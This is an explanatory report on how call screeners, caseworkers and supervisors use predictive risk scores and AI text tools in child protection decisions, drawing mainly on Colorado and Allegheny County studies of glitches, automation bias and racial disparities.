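# Human practitioners and AI in child welfare decisions

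## Where AI enters a child protection case and what practitioners do with it

Child protection agencies take reports that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child, decide which reports to investigate, and in the gravest cases remove a child from home. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), which describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, puts the number of calls in the United States at four million a year, concerning about a tenth of the country's children. Over the past decade, a number of agencies have started using software in this work. Some of it estimates, from old records, how likely a child is to end up in foster care. Newer products record meetings and write up the notes, or draft reports. In nearly all of these agencies, a practitioner (a call screener, a caseworker or a supervisor) has the final say. The value of that final say depends partly on the stage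 of the case at which the software is used, and on what the practitioner can see at that moment that the records leave out.

### From referral to removal

A case begins with a referral, which is a report to the agency. In the Colorado county, about three quarters of referrals came from people legally required to report, such as school staff, police officers and doctors. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and most referrals go to a team of about five social workers, led by a supervisor, that meets the next weekday morning. One member looks up the family's earlier referrals and any criminal justice contact while another types notes into a shared document. The team talks until it agrees whether to screen the referral in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. Some screened-out families get a visit or an offer of voluntary help. The rest hear nothing and often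 never learn that anyone reported them.

Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, works much the same way. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019), a report by the people who built the county's scoring tool, describes teams with at least one supervisor and two caseworkers. The supervisor approves each decision, and a second supervisor must review any decision to screen out a child under six. But Douglas County historically screened out 30% to 40% of referrals, compared with about 70% in the larger county.

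An investigator who takes on a screened-in referral visits the home and speaks with the alleged victims, the alleged perpetrators and the person who made the report. In the larger county, the investigator also has 60 days to complete risk and safety forms, and decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. The investigator may then recommend voluntary services, mandatory services or, in extreme situations, removal of the child from home into foster care or protective custody. A judge normally has to approve a removal beforehand or soon after, and the parents can contest it.

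Agencies keep extensive records on families who stay involved with them. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), which draws on one agency's anonymised files, describes six-month service plans that set goals for family members to reach before the agency closes the case. Alongside the plans, caseworkers keep running notes of visits, correspondence and observations, which can serve as evidence in legal proceedings. Caseworkers at the Canadian agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) also record internal discussions and every service delivered.

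### Checklists, risk models and text tools

The oldest kind of tool is a form. A worker answers fixed questions about the family, each answer carries points, and the total places the family in a band such as low, moderate or high risk. The National Council on Crime and Delinquency (NCCD) developed the best-known set of these forms in the United States, Structured Decision Making, which has separate forms for separate decisions. In an agency that NCCD (2017) studied, workers usually completed the risk assessment toward the end of an investigation, too late to affect the decision to investigate. NCCD tested whether extra questions, including whether the father or another man in the household had a job, would improve the classification. The agency's staff wanted "high risk" to mean the same thing whatever the youngest child's ethnicity.

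A predictive risk model is a statistical model that estimates, from past records, the chance of a later event such as removal. It draws those records directly from the agency's database instead of using the form. The Colorado model's developers trained it on about 500,000 records of children in referrals from 2010 to 2014. They gave it several hundred features, mostly about past contact with the agency, and left out race, ethnicity and disability. The model uses logistic regression, which estimates the chance as 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a weighted sum of the features. A penalty called LASSO pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The software then sorts the estimates into bands numbered from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest) and shows workers the band number as the risk score.

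Grimon and Mills report an area under the curve of 0.76 for this model. This means that in a randomly chosen pair of children, one whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the removed child has the higher estimate about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The Colorado score does not use the current allegation, because the text of incoming referrals never reaches the state's servers. FREOPP (2026), an advocacy group that favours these models, bases its case on this division of labour, in which hotline and safety assessments use new information, the model adds history, and the two complement each other. According to the State of Oregon, a tool it dropped in 2022 did use the allegations. That tool estimated the chance of removal if the agency investigated, and the chance of a later investigation if it did not. Scores can also be used after screening. *Predictive Risk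 Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied supervisors in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, who received scores during investigations.

Practitioners can use AI text tools wherever a case produces writing, from the first home visit to the report for the judge. Transcription tools record meetings and produce transcripts, summaries or draft case records. Other tools work from existing documents. Schwartz's *Using AI to Improve Child Welfare*, a report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, describes tools that answer policy questions, condense long case histories and help with documentation. A chatbot for staff in the District of Columbia draws only on approved policy documents and never on case files, according to *AI in Child Welfare* (2026), a federal newsletter from Child Welfare Information Gateway. A caseworker who attended a meeting and reads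 the generated summary can tell at once if it contains something the mother never said, whereas nobody can tell at the time whether a score giving a 48% chance was right.

Tools that predict and tools that generate text are beginning to overlap. The National Children's Advocacy Center's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Wilkins and Benett (2025) asked ChatGPT and 581 social workers predictive questions about 12 anonymised referrals. ChatGPT's forecasts were closer to the outcomes than the average social worker's on 11 of the 12, but the difference was not statistically significant and the number of referrals was very small.

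### What the practitioner contributes

The practitioner's most basic role is to decide. Managers in the Colorado county encouraged teams to look at the score but left them free to ignore it. Trainers used examples in which following the score would be a mistake. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse will tend to score low, even though state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history will probably score high, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. In both examples it is correct to override the tool, which means making a decision that departs from what it recommends or implies.

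Practitioners can be right to disagree with a tool when they know a fact missing from its data, and supplying such facts is a large part of their job. In interviews and observation at one agency, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found that how much screeners relied on a tool depended on what they knew about a family beyond the model's inputs. Practitioners also check for errors, including their own. In Douglas County, the intake manager and an administrator planned to share the work of reviewing referrals that scored high but that a team wanted to screen out.

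Other duties come later in the case and have been studied much less. The caseworker is the author of the record and may have to defend it as a witness in court, including any sentence that software drafted. The caseworker also explains the agency's decisions to the family. Workers in Colorado knew the model's inputs and what it predicted, but they were not told why a particular score was high or low, and an agreement between the designers and the county kept the list of features that remained after the penalty was applied confidential. If a father had asked about his children's score, a worker could have described the model only in general terms.

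### Wrong decisions, and wrong uses of a tool

Screening can lead an agency to investigate a family without need (a false positive) or to close the referral of a child in danger (a false negative). With a fixed number of investigators, the two errors are linked because each visit to one family takes time from another. A team that simply screens in more referrals will miss fewer children in danger but investigate more families without need.

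Practitioners can also misuse the tool through automation bias, which means accepting its output without adequate checking. When Douglas County was planning its tool, staff worried that a team shown a high score at the outset would screen the referral in without further thought. Over four weeks, the county tried showing the score before the team's discussion and then after it. It chose to show the score only once the team had reached a decision, which the team could then reconsider. It withheld scores from investigators to avoid interfering with their clinical judgment. The county recognised that an investigator sent out because of a high score might therefore see only a trivial allegation and wonder what the visit was for.

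Practitioners can also err by ignoring a tool that would have helped. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, a study of Douglas County's caseworkers, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) list several ways that officials in earlier research treated scores. Some defer to them, some use them but correct for flaws with local knowledge, some comply only superficially because policy demands it, and some resist openly. These responses can be hard for an outsider to tell apart. A team that agrees with a score may have checked it carefully or not at all. The number of overrides alone does not show whether they were good decisions, because judging that requires knowing what happened to the children afterwards.

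### What a score of 20 means

Next to each score, the Colorado tool displayed the predicted percentage chance that the agency would remove the child within two years. Douglas County's tool did the same with its own figures. The table shows the expected result for 100 children at each score if a team assumed the agency would remove all of them.

| County and score | Expected removals within two years, per 100 children | Wrong predictions if a team treats all 100 as "will be removed" |
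|---|---|---|
| Colorado trial county, 20 | 48 | 52 |
| Colorado trial county, 15 | 14 | 86 |
| Colorado trial county, 1 | fewer than 0.5 | more than 99.5 |
| Douglas County, 20 | 35 | 65 |

Even a child who scores 20, the top of the scale, will probably not be removed from home. The score still helps a team that can visit only three families in ten, because a child with a 20 in the trial county had roughly a hundred times the predicted chance of removal of a child with a 1. But the score is a rank, and the chance of removal for a child with a 20 varies from place to place. Grimon and Mills found that teams appear to have discussed only the score, never the percentage. A worker who hears "twenty out of twenty" could easily think removal is almost certain.

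The displayed percentages may also have been too high. About 2% of the children in the trial were removed during its 17 months. If one child in twenty had a score of 20 and 48% of those children went into care, that group alone would account for 2.4 removals per 100 children, more than the trial's total. The shorter follow-up could also explain the difference, or the county may have had fewer top-scoring children than the state as a whole.

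The 52 wrong predictions do not necessarily mean that visiting those families would be unnecessary, because a child can need a visit and benefit from it without ever needing foster care.

### Removal as a measure of harm

The models predict removal because agencies record it reliably and because it usually signals serious concern. The Douglas County developers tried four outcomes before choosing it. But because removal is an agency's decision, a child whom a parent hurts badly but no investigator visits counts in the training data as fine, and a prediction of removal counts as correct even if the child was taken from home without good reason. If an agency removed children from some kinds of family more readily than from others at the same level of danger, the model can learn that pattern along with the real signs of risk, even when race is not among its inputs. Most of the Colorado model's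 predictive power came from past involvement with the agency, so a family that neighbours or schools often report tends to score higher, whether or not the reports were well founded.

The score can also change the outcome it is meant to predict. Baron and colleagues found that foster care placements rose for the highest-risk children once supervisors saw the scores. That may well have been the right decision, but an agency that later counted those placements as proof of the model's accuracy would partly be measuring its own response to the scores.

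There is decent evidence that the scores track real harm. Grimon and Mills compared them with hospital records that the developers had never had. Among children whose teams weren't shown the score, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment. This is a better test than predicting removals, which depend on caseworkers' decisions. It is still indirect, because most injuries are accidents and doctors record maltreatment far less often than it occurs. In Douglas County, Vaithianathan and colleagues checked their scores against referrals for severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents, though they were testing a tool they had built.

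### Trauma and the right to be heard

Families are affected by more than the accuracy of a decision. Trauma-informed practice recognises the effects of trauma and aims to provide safety, trust, choice and collaboration, and to avoid causing new harm. An investigation can frighten a child even when it is justified. The Canadian agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* acknowledged that long involvement with the system can be intrusive and stressful for families, and that it takes caseworkers away from others who need them. On this view, a false positive harms the family as well as wasting an investigator's time.

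Participation means that children and parents can be heard, and can answer the evidence, in decisions about them. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child who is capable of forming views the right to express them freely in all matters affecting the child, and requires states to give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The child must also be able to be heard in judicial and administrative proceedings, directly or through a representative. Article 9 lets parents and other interested parties take part in proceedings about separating a child from its parents. The United States signed the convention in 1995 but has never ratified it, so American families depend on constitutional due process and state law.

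Children and families hardly participate in screening. The team decides before anyone from the agency has spoken to the child about the new allegation, and the score comes from records that the family may never have seen. An old mistake in those records can raise the score before anyone asks the people who could correct it. Their first real chance to do so comes when an investigator contacts them, and in the trial county the investigator did not have the score.

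### Federal policy and the state of research in 2026

Only a handful of American agencies use predictive risk models, and the federal government wants more to do so. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief dated 5 March from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF, part of the Department of Health and Human Services), calls the predictive accuracy of manual checklists "minimal" and describes predictive models as more accurate, more consistent and far less costly to run. It lists uses beyond the hotline, including overseeing open investigations, assigning staff and matching children with foster carers. *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), a later ACF funding notice, offered $6 million for ten three-year projects. Applicants had to say how they would recalibrate their models over time and whether their risk thresholds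 suited the jurisdiction, "including opportunities for clinical overrides". The notice also bars spending on diversity and equity activities, including research, to the extent the law allows. This could complicate grantees' efforts to study unwarranted disparity, meaning different treatment of groups of children with the same underlying risk.

ACF's awards for testing predictive analytics went to eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, said in an interview for StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* that the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making". They were due to start on 30 September 2026, so they have no results yet. The July newsletter from Child Welfare Information Gateway carried ACF's advice to keep a "human in the loop" and warned of overreliance on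 automated output. It recommended that agencies require review of generated text and keep an audit trail, because the tools can produce false statements that sound confident. This advice is sound but limited, because a reviewer with a full caseload and only two minutes for the check still counts as a human in the loop.

Recent reviewers are much less confident than ACF. Bull and colleagues (2025), whose abstract appears in the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography, found eleven studies of machine learning models for child protection. Only four of the models were tested for fairness between groups, and only four studies gave enough detail for others to reproduce the model. All eleven had an unclear or high risk of bias, which here means weaknesses in method that could distort the results. Yu and Rose (2025), in *Algorithmic-Assisted Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Practice*,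 reviewed nine studies of tools at various stages of the system and reported significant gaps in methods and evidence. Gardiner and colleagues (2026) found 53 articles on AI in social work between 2014 and 2024 but still called for research on basic questions such as how many social workers use it.

ACF and the reviewers assessed partly different things. ACF relied on trials and similar studies of what happens when agencies give workers a score, while Bull and colleagues graded how the models were built. A poorly documented model could still help a good team. What the team does with the score is the least studied part. Eiermann and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of how child welfare workers interact with scores, which relied on interviews after the fact. The bibliography lists at least two more, by Kawakami and colleagues and by Gibbs and colleagues (2024), which together cover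 at most three agencies.

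## Allegheny County: whether call screeners catch wrong risk scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using a predictive risk model at its child protection hotline in August 2016. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports that the hotline records about 15,000 calls a year. During the tool's first year and a half, a software fault caused it to show call screeners many wrong scores. The county later let researchers study how the screeners had responded. Showing screeners false scores on purpose would be unethical, so this was a rare chance to see whether they follow wrong scores.

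### How the tool works

The county calls its model the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A screener takes the call, often phones others who know the family, such as a school or doctor, and looks up everyone named in the referral in the county's databases. The screener then runs the tool, which searches the same databases for the children, parents and alleged perpetrators. The first version used demographics, past contact with child welfare, and criminal, juvenile justice, behavioural health and public welfare records.

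That version had two models, trained on referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. One estimated the chance that the agency would place a child outside the home after an investigation, and the other the chance that someone would refer the child again. The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener only the highest score across both models and all children in the referral. A referral with a top re-referral score of 15 and a top placement score of 17 would appear as a 17.

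If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the tool also flagged the referral as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the flag only made investigation the default, and a supervisor could override it and close the referral. A high re-referral score did not trigger the flag, so a referral could score 20 without being flagged.

The score matters only when the agency can choose whether to investigate. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a caller alleges physical, sexual or other abuse, and these referrals made up 21% of the county's total in 2017. The other 79% concerned matters such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. For these, the screener recommends whether to investigate and the supervisor decides. The caseworker who then visits the family does not see the score.

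### The glitch

The main fault was in the live database queries, which sometimes returned zero instead of the true value. Suppose a mother had five earlier referrals and the query returned none. The tool might then show a score of 13 instead of 18, and the flag would be missing. But the screener could still open the mother's file and see all five referrals.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. They used data from January 2015 to December 2017, 19 months before the tool and 17 months with it. They excluded referrals that the law required the agency to investigate, referrals on families already under investigation, and referrals without a score, which left 11,802. The researchers worked with the county's staff, and Chouldechova had earlier published a study of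 the tool with some of its developers, so the work is not fully independent.

Screeners paid attention to the tool. After it was introduced, the agency still investigated about 45% of referrals, probably because it had a fixed number of investigators, but it chose different referrals. Among those whose correct score warranted a flag, the share screened in rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it.

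Call screeners' decisions matched the correct score, which they could not see, better than the score on the screen. Among referrals shown with a score between 11 and 15, screeners screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families they visited in this range, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that the screeners had seen real signs of need.

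The study found a smaller difference in the other direction. Staff screened in 66% of all flagged referrals but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. This difference is the most direct sign that screeners resisted false alarms, but it is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Missed flags and false alarms

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2022 preprint by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, extends the earlier paper of the same main title and gives a fuller account of how often the tool was wrong. It uses a somewhat different sample with higher screening rates, so its percentages should not be combined with the earlier ones. The table covers 10,946 referrals after the tool's launch.

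| What the tool should have shown | What it showed | Referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 891 |
| Flag | No flag | 1,958 |
| No flag | Flag | 41 |
| No flag | No flag | 8,056 |

The glitch hid more than two thirds of the flags that should have appeared, and it created very few false ones. The displayed score was correct in only about 22% of referrals, too low in 53%, and too high in 24%. Most errors were small, though, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points.

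The preprint uses logistic regression to compare referrals that should have had the same score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. If the displayed score was too low, the odds of screening in were about 1.7 times those for a correctly scored referral. For example, if a correctly scored referral had a 50% chance of being investigated, a comparable one with too low a score would have a 63% chance. This is probably because the glitch did not affect families at random. A false zero changes nothing for a family with no history, so the affected families probably had more in their files to worry a screener. Investigators were also more likely to offer these families services or reopen an old case.

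The evidence on false alarms is much thinner. With only 41 wrongly flagged referrals, chance alone could move a rate such as 57% by about 15 percentage points either way. If the 2020 paper relied on a similar number, its gap between 57% and 66% could easily be noise. In the preprint, staff appeared more likely to screen in referrals with a false flag than similar referrals without one, though the result missed the researchers' strict significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02). Investigators seemed less likely to find that those families needed services. Fogliato and colleagues read this as a hint of automation bias. If they are right, some families were investigated only because of the software error.

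Staff screened in referrals that should have had a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. This is puzzling because the rate for the whole group had risen after the tool was introduced. If the flag had caused the rise, the rate should have been lower when the flag was missing. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that most of these referrals still showed fairly high scores, and that the tool may have made screeners pay more attention to family history in general.

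### Why the glitch was easy to work around

The screeners may never have noticed that the scores were wrong. The results would look much the same if they had read the file, formed a view and given the score little weight. The studies show that screeners used other information, which is valuable, but not that they recognized wrong scores, for example by seeing a 13 and thinking it should be an 18.

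The glitch was unusually easy to work around because the correct facts were on another screen. A mistake in the underlying record, such as another person's conviction attached to a father's name, would both distort the score and mislead the screener. The studies also don't show how well screeners handle the model's ordinary mistakes, in which it has the right inputs but still predicts badly, because they measure decisions mainly against the correct score, which is itself only a prediction.

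Some of the differences between the scores came from changes in the case records rather than software errors. The researchers recalculated the scores from later records, by which time the agency might, for example, have decided that a different adult was the perpetrator. The researchers thought such changes had less effect than the false zeros. But an investigation can add information to the file, which could push the recalculated score towards the decision staff had already made. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the glitch, so nobody can completely separate the two causes.

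De-Arteaga and colleagues also asked whether experience had helped, since staff who worked at the hotline before August 2016 had learned to read the records without a score, and newer staff might rely on it more. Fogliato and colleagues checked the screeners who had handled at least 500 referrals both before and after the tool's launch, and found that their decisions had also moved closer to the correct score. So staff turnover does not explain the change. But the check does not cover people hired after the launch, because everyone in this group had worked without the tool.

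### The 2019 evaluation

Even if screeners use a tool sensibly, it may not improve the agency's decisions. To study this question for the county, Stanford researchers Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. Their March 2019 report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, included only referrals that the agency could choose not to investigate. It excluded the tool's first four months, when the county produced a score only if a child in the referral already had a county record. That rule left out many newborns whose parents the agency knew well.

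One of their methods was an interrupted time series, which fits a line to monthly results and tests whether the line jumps or bends when a policy begins. In simplified form, the model was:

Outcome = β0 + β1·time + β2·law + β3·law·(months since law) + β4·tool + β5·tool·(months since tool) + error

Here "law" changes from 0 to 1 when Pennsylvania's amended child protection law took effect at the end of 2014, and "tool" changes from 0 to 1 in December 2016. β4 is the jump when the tool came into full use, and β5 is the change in the monthly trend afterwards. The researchers also ran regressions that adjusted for child and household characteristics.

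They counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the investigation led to further action or someone referred the child again within 60 days, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody referred the child again in that time. These measures are rough because a screen-out counts as accurate even if the child was harmed, as long as nobody reported it.

By these measures, decisions to screen in became more accurate, although part of the improvement faded over time. Decisions to screen out may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged four to six. The share of children screened in had been falling before the tool was introduced, then stopped falling. The researchers had expected no substantial change in workload.

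They had also expected screeners to become more consistent with one another, since everyone would see the same score for the same family. They tested this with the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals in each period and found no significant change. Eleven people may be too few to reveal a real effect, especially within age or racial groups, so the tool may still have made decisions more consistent. But in 2019 there was no evidence that the score had reduced differences between screeners.

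The county also changed other rules when it brought the tool into full use. It had required a home visit to any household with a child under seven before deciding whether to investigate. It lowered the cutoff to four, which may explain the results for children aged four to six. It added mandatory visits for other families, including those with four or more referrals in two years and no investigation. It also asked screeners, who had mainly gathered information for the supervisor, to recommend a decision. The evaluation therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and these policies.

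These changes also make the glitch studies harder to interpret. De-Arteaga and colleagues attributed the sudden rise in investigations of high-scoring families to the tool partly because they saw no change in county policy around its launch. The home-visit rules followed about four months later, so they cannot explain a jump in August 2016, but they could have affected screening decisions in later months.

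The evaluation period overlaps with at least a year of the data in which De-Arteaga and colleagues found wrong scores. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince were therefore evaluating a tool that often displayed the wrong score and failed to show many of its flags. A tool that worked properly might have done better, but it might also have led to more needless investigations if screeners do defer to flags.

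### What the county changed in 2018

The figures above all describe the first version of the model, because the county changed it in 2018, after the periods covered by the glitch studies and the Stanford evaluation. The county stopped using public welfare records in November of that year. It also added the general type of allegation, such as "Neglect" or "Caregiver Substance Abuse", because workers had wanted the current allegation to count. By 2022 researchers were describing the score simply as the likelihood that a child would be placed outside the home within two years.

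### What screeners knew about the score

About five years after the launch, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the hotline to study how staff used the revised tool. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), they spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. Four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool. The study is too small to show how common any practice was, but it gives a much better idea of what happens between the score and the decision.

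In one case, the score seemed high because the referral included a child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff found no other immediate danger and overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller was worried about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool could not account for the visit, and staff screened the referral in. Workers also watched for parents in custody disputes who kept reporting each other, since every new referral could raise the score.

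These accounts support De-Arteaga and colleagues' explanation that screeners had checked the score against other information. They do not prove that the screeners were right, since a screener who dismisses a series of referrals as a feud between parents may be dismissing a true one.

Most workers knew very little about how the model worked. They had learned how to run it, but few remembered anyone telling them which facts it used or how much each one counted. The county published technical documents online but told its staff little, because the designers feared that workers would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

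So the workers experimented with the tool. They bet with one another on the scores. Some ran it without a family member, then with that person included, to see how much the score changed. They discussed surprising results across the office, although the official procedure gave each referral to one screener and one supervisor. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 when the tool ran again on what appeared to be the same information.

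Workers often guessed correctly what affected the score. They believed, correctly, that earlier referrals and younger victims raised it. They also thought larger families scored higher, which was only partly right, because the model gave extra weight to more parents and alleged perpetrators but slightly less to more children. Some thought the allegation made no difference, though the county had added it to the model years earlier. One worker who knew it counted was wary of entering too many allegations in case they raised the score unfairly. Keeping the model's details secret had not prevented the behaviour it was meant to prevent, and had left other workers correcting for things the model did not do.

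### Pressure to agree

Workers also had reasons to follow a score they did not believe. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the flags. Workers knew of no official limit on overrides, but felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one. One supervisor described helping screeners who saw no safety concern but wondered whether they had to send the case for investigation anyway. The supervisor said staff did not want to be accused of "not using the tool". Some workers admitted that they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgment.

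Overriding a flag also took more work. The supervisor had to write an explanation, which the designers intended to prompt reflection and give staff a way to report errors. Workers found it tedious. They rarely received a useful reply, and some said the replies mostly explained why the score had been right. Several had given up sending comments.

Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. The glitch studies use data from 2016 and 2017, when the tool was new and many staff were used to working without it, so the same staff might have caught fewer errors five years later. But the evidence that disagreement declined is the workers' own impressions, and nobody has repeated the glitch comparison with later data.

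People can also misjudge how much a score affects them. One screener said the tool had never changed a recommendation, but during the observation switched from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score that was still too low to trigger the flag. Other workers said they used the score when they were unsure, and one said they relied on it more when in a hurry. A hurried screener has the least time to check the records for evidence that the score is wrong.

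Some disagreements were about the purpose of screening. Workers mostly asked whether a child was safe now, while the model predicted placement over two years. Its designers wanted it to add a longer-term view. Some workers accepted that in principle but did not know how to combine a two-year prediction with a decision about immediate safety. Others thought the decision should not take a long-term prediction into account. A worker who screens out a child with a high score may therefore have understood the score but judged it irrelevant to the allegation.

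Supervisors also heard complaints from caseworkers who considered some investigations needless. A supervisor who had screened in a referral because of its score found the decision hard to explain, since the caseworker had never seen the score.

### The help workers asked for

Workers wanted to know which people and which facts had raised a score, and by how much. Some wanted to remove a factor and see how the score changed. They found scores from about 10 to 14 especially frustrating, because the number didn't help them decide and the screen showed nothing else. They also wanted feedback on the model to lead to changes. Kawakami and colleagues recommended that agencies give workers better feedback on how their decisions turned out.

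In a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) discussed ten possible designs with 12 of the screeners and supervisors. The workers generally liked ideas that would help them understand the score, influence it or respond to it, but were less comfortable with some of the thinking behind statistical prediction. One design showed what had happened to similar families in the past, and the paper's title reflects a common objection. A screener trying to understand one family may not see why another family's outcome should count.

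The researchers showed workers sketches and sample cases, so the study shows what workers wanted, not whether it would improve their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought a fuller display could help or hurt. If the tool had listed its inputs during the glitch, a screener might have spotted a false zero at once. But they might also have trusted the list and never opened the file that showed the mother's five earlier referrals.

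## Allegheny County: whether human decisions narrow racial gaps

About 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but about half of the referrals to its hotline involve a Black child. Before the county introduced the risk score, staff also screened in those referrals more often than referrals of white children. Studies of the tool's effect on this gap seem to conflict. One found that workers narrowed a gap that the score alone would have widened, while another found that the tool narrowed a gap that workers had produced without it.

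### What the score alone would have done

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated what would have happened if the score alone had decided which referrals to investigate, an algorithm-only comparison. They used 47,746 records of Black and white children from August 2016 to May 2018, counting a child again for each new referral. Under their rule, every referral with a score of 15 or more would be investigated and the rest closed. The county has never used such a rule, but they tested it because critics feared that an agency short of money might one day automate screening.

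A rule that screened in every child scoring 15 or higher would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff screened in 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. The researchers chose 15 because the tool labels scores of 15 and above as high risk, and because the rule would have investigated roughly as many children as staff did. A cutoff of 15 gives nearly the widest gap of any cutoff from 10 to 20, but the gap under staff decisions was narrower than the gap at any of these cutoffs.

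It would be easy to conclude that staff overrode the score in favour of Black families. The paper's counts point the other way.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 15 or more | 71% | 51% |
| Screened in, of those scoring 15 or more | 69% | 65% |
| Screened in, of those scoring below 15 | 45% | 40% |

Within each band, staff were slightly more likely to screen in a Black child. (The paper's text gives 29.5% as the share of all white children whom staff screened in against the score, but its counts imply 19.5%, which this table uses.) The gap narrowed because staff followed the score only loosely. Under a strict cutoff, a 20-point difference in the share of children with high scores would become a 20-point difference in investigation rates. Because staff investigated about 67% of the high-scoring band and 42% of the other, the difference in scores led to only a quarter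 of that, or 5 points. The rest of the 9-point gap arose within the bands, perhaps partly because Black children had more of the very highest scores.

A narrower racial gap in workers' decisions than in the scores is weak evidence of good judgement. Staff who decided every referral by coin toss would have produced no gap, but their decisions would have been terrible. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much of the difference workers removed had been unjustified. They also used the corrected scores, although the glitch showed staff many wrong scores for most of the period. Some of the apparent disagreement was therefore with scores that nobody at the hotline had seen.

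The rule was slightly more accurate than staff, at 51.0% against 46.5%. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the agency removed the child within two years or someone referred the child again within two months, and a closed referral as correct if neither happened. This measure favours the model because its designers trained it on similar outcomes. The decisions also affect the outcomes used to judge them, since a child is less likely to enter foster care if nobody investigates.

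### How workers explained the narrower gap

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Seven of the 13 said explicitly that they did not base decisions on a family's race. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome."

Most of the screeners' explanations were about weighing facts together. One screener had a referral about a mother of four whose friend had accused her of using drugs. The score was 11, which the screener considered low. But some of the children were young, one had recently missed school, and some had pressing dental problems. The screener recommended an investigation, and said that one or two of these facts alone would not have been enough. Another referral scored 20 because the family had a long history with public services. The screener wanted to close it because the child was already in custody and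 an investigation would have achieved nothing.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by the same team, describes a harder case. A relative reported a filthy house, cocaine use and an unsupervised one-year-old, and the parents' records included past drug problems. A worker visited and found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year and a father with a job, but the father said he was using drugs again. Old records could raise the score in such a case, but a screener could not learn from them what the worker saw on the visit.

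Nine of the 13 workers thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public systems, and too low if they had little. One cited families with private insurance, whose therapists do not appear in the county's data. Because Black families in the county have more contact with these systems on average, a worker who corrected for this problem would tend to narrow the racial gap without thinking about race. The county has replied that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. One supervisor pointed out that workers could still be right if families on benefits also had more of the other records that raised the score.

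Five screeners thought about race as a source of bias in who gets reported. One was reviewing a referral about a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals. His dentist had known for five years that he was missing appointments, and the screener thought the dentist had not reported the family because the boy was white. Staff also discussed doubtful referrals across their cubicles, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that this reduced individual biases.

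These accounts are plausible, but the workers were explaining decisions from three to five years earlier, and the interviewers had shown them figures on the racial gap. Testing the accounts would require examining individual overrides to see which facts prompted them.

### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan compared decisions made before and after the tool's launch in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, published in a peer-reviewed journal in July 2026. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics consultancy. They disclose all this in the paper. Rittenhouse did not help design the tool.

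Their data cover 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, all of which the agency could choose not to investigate. They counted a referral as Black if it included at least one Black child. In simplified form, their model was:

Screened in = β0·Black + β1·after + β2·(Black × after) + controls + error

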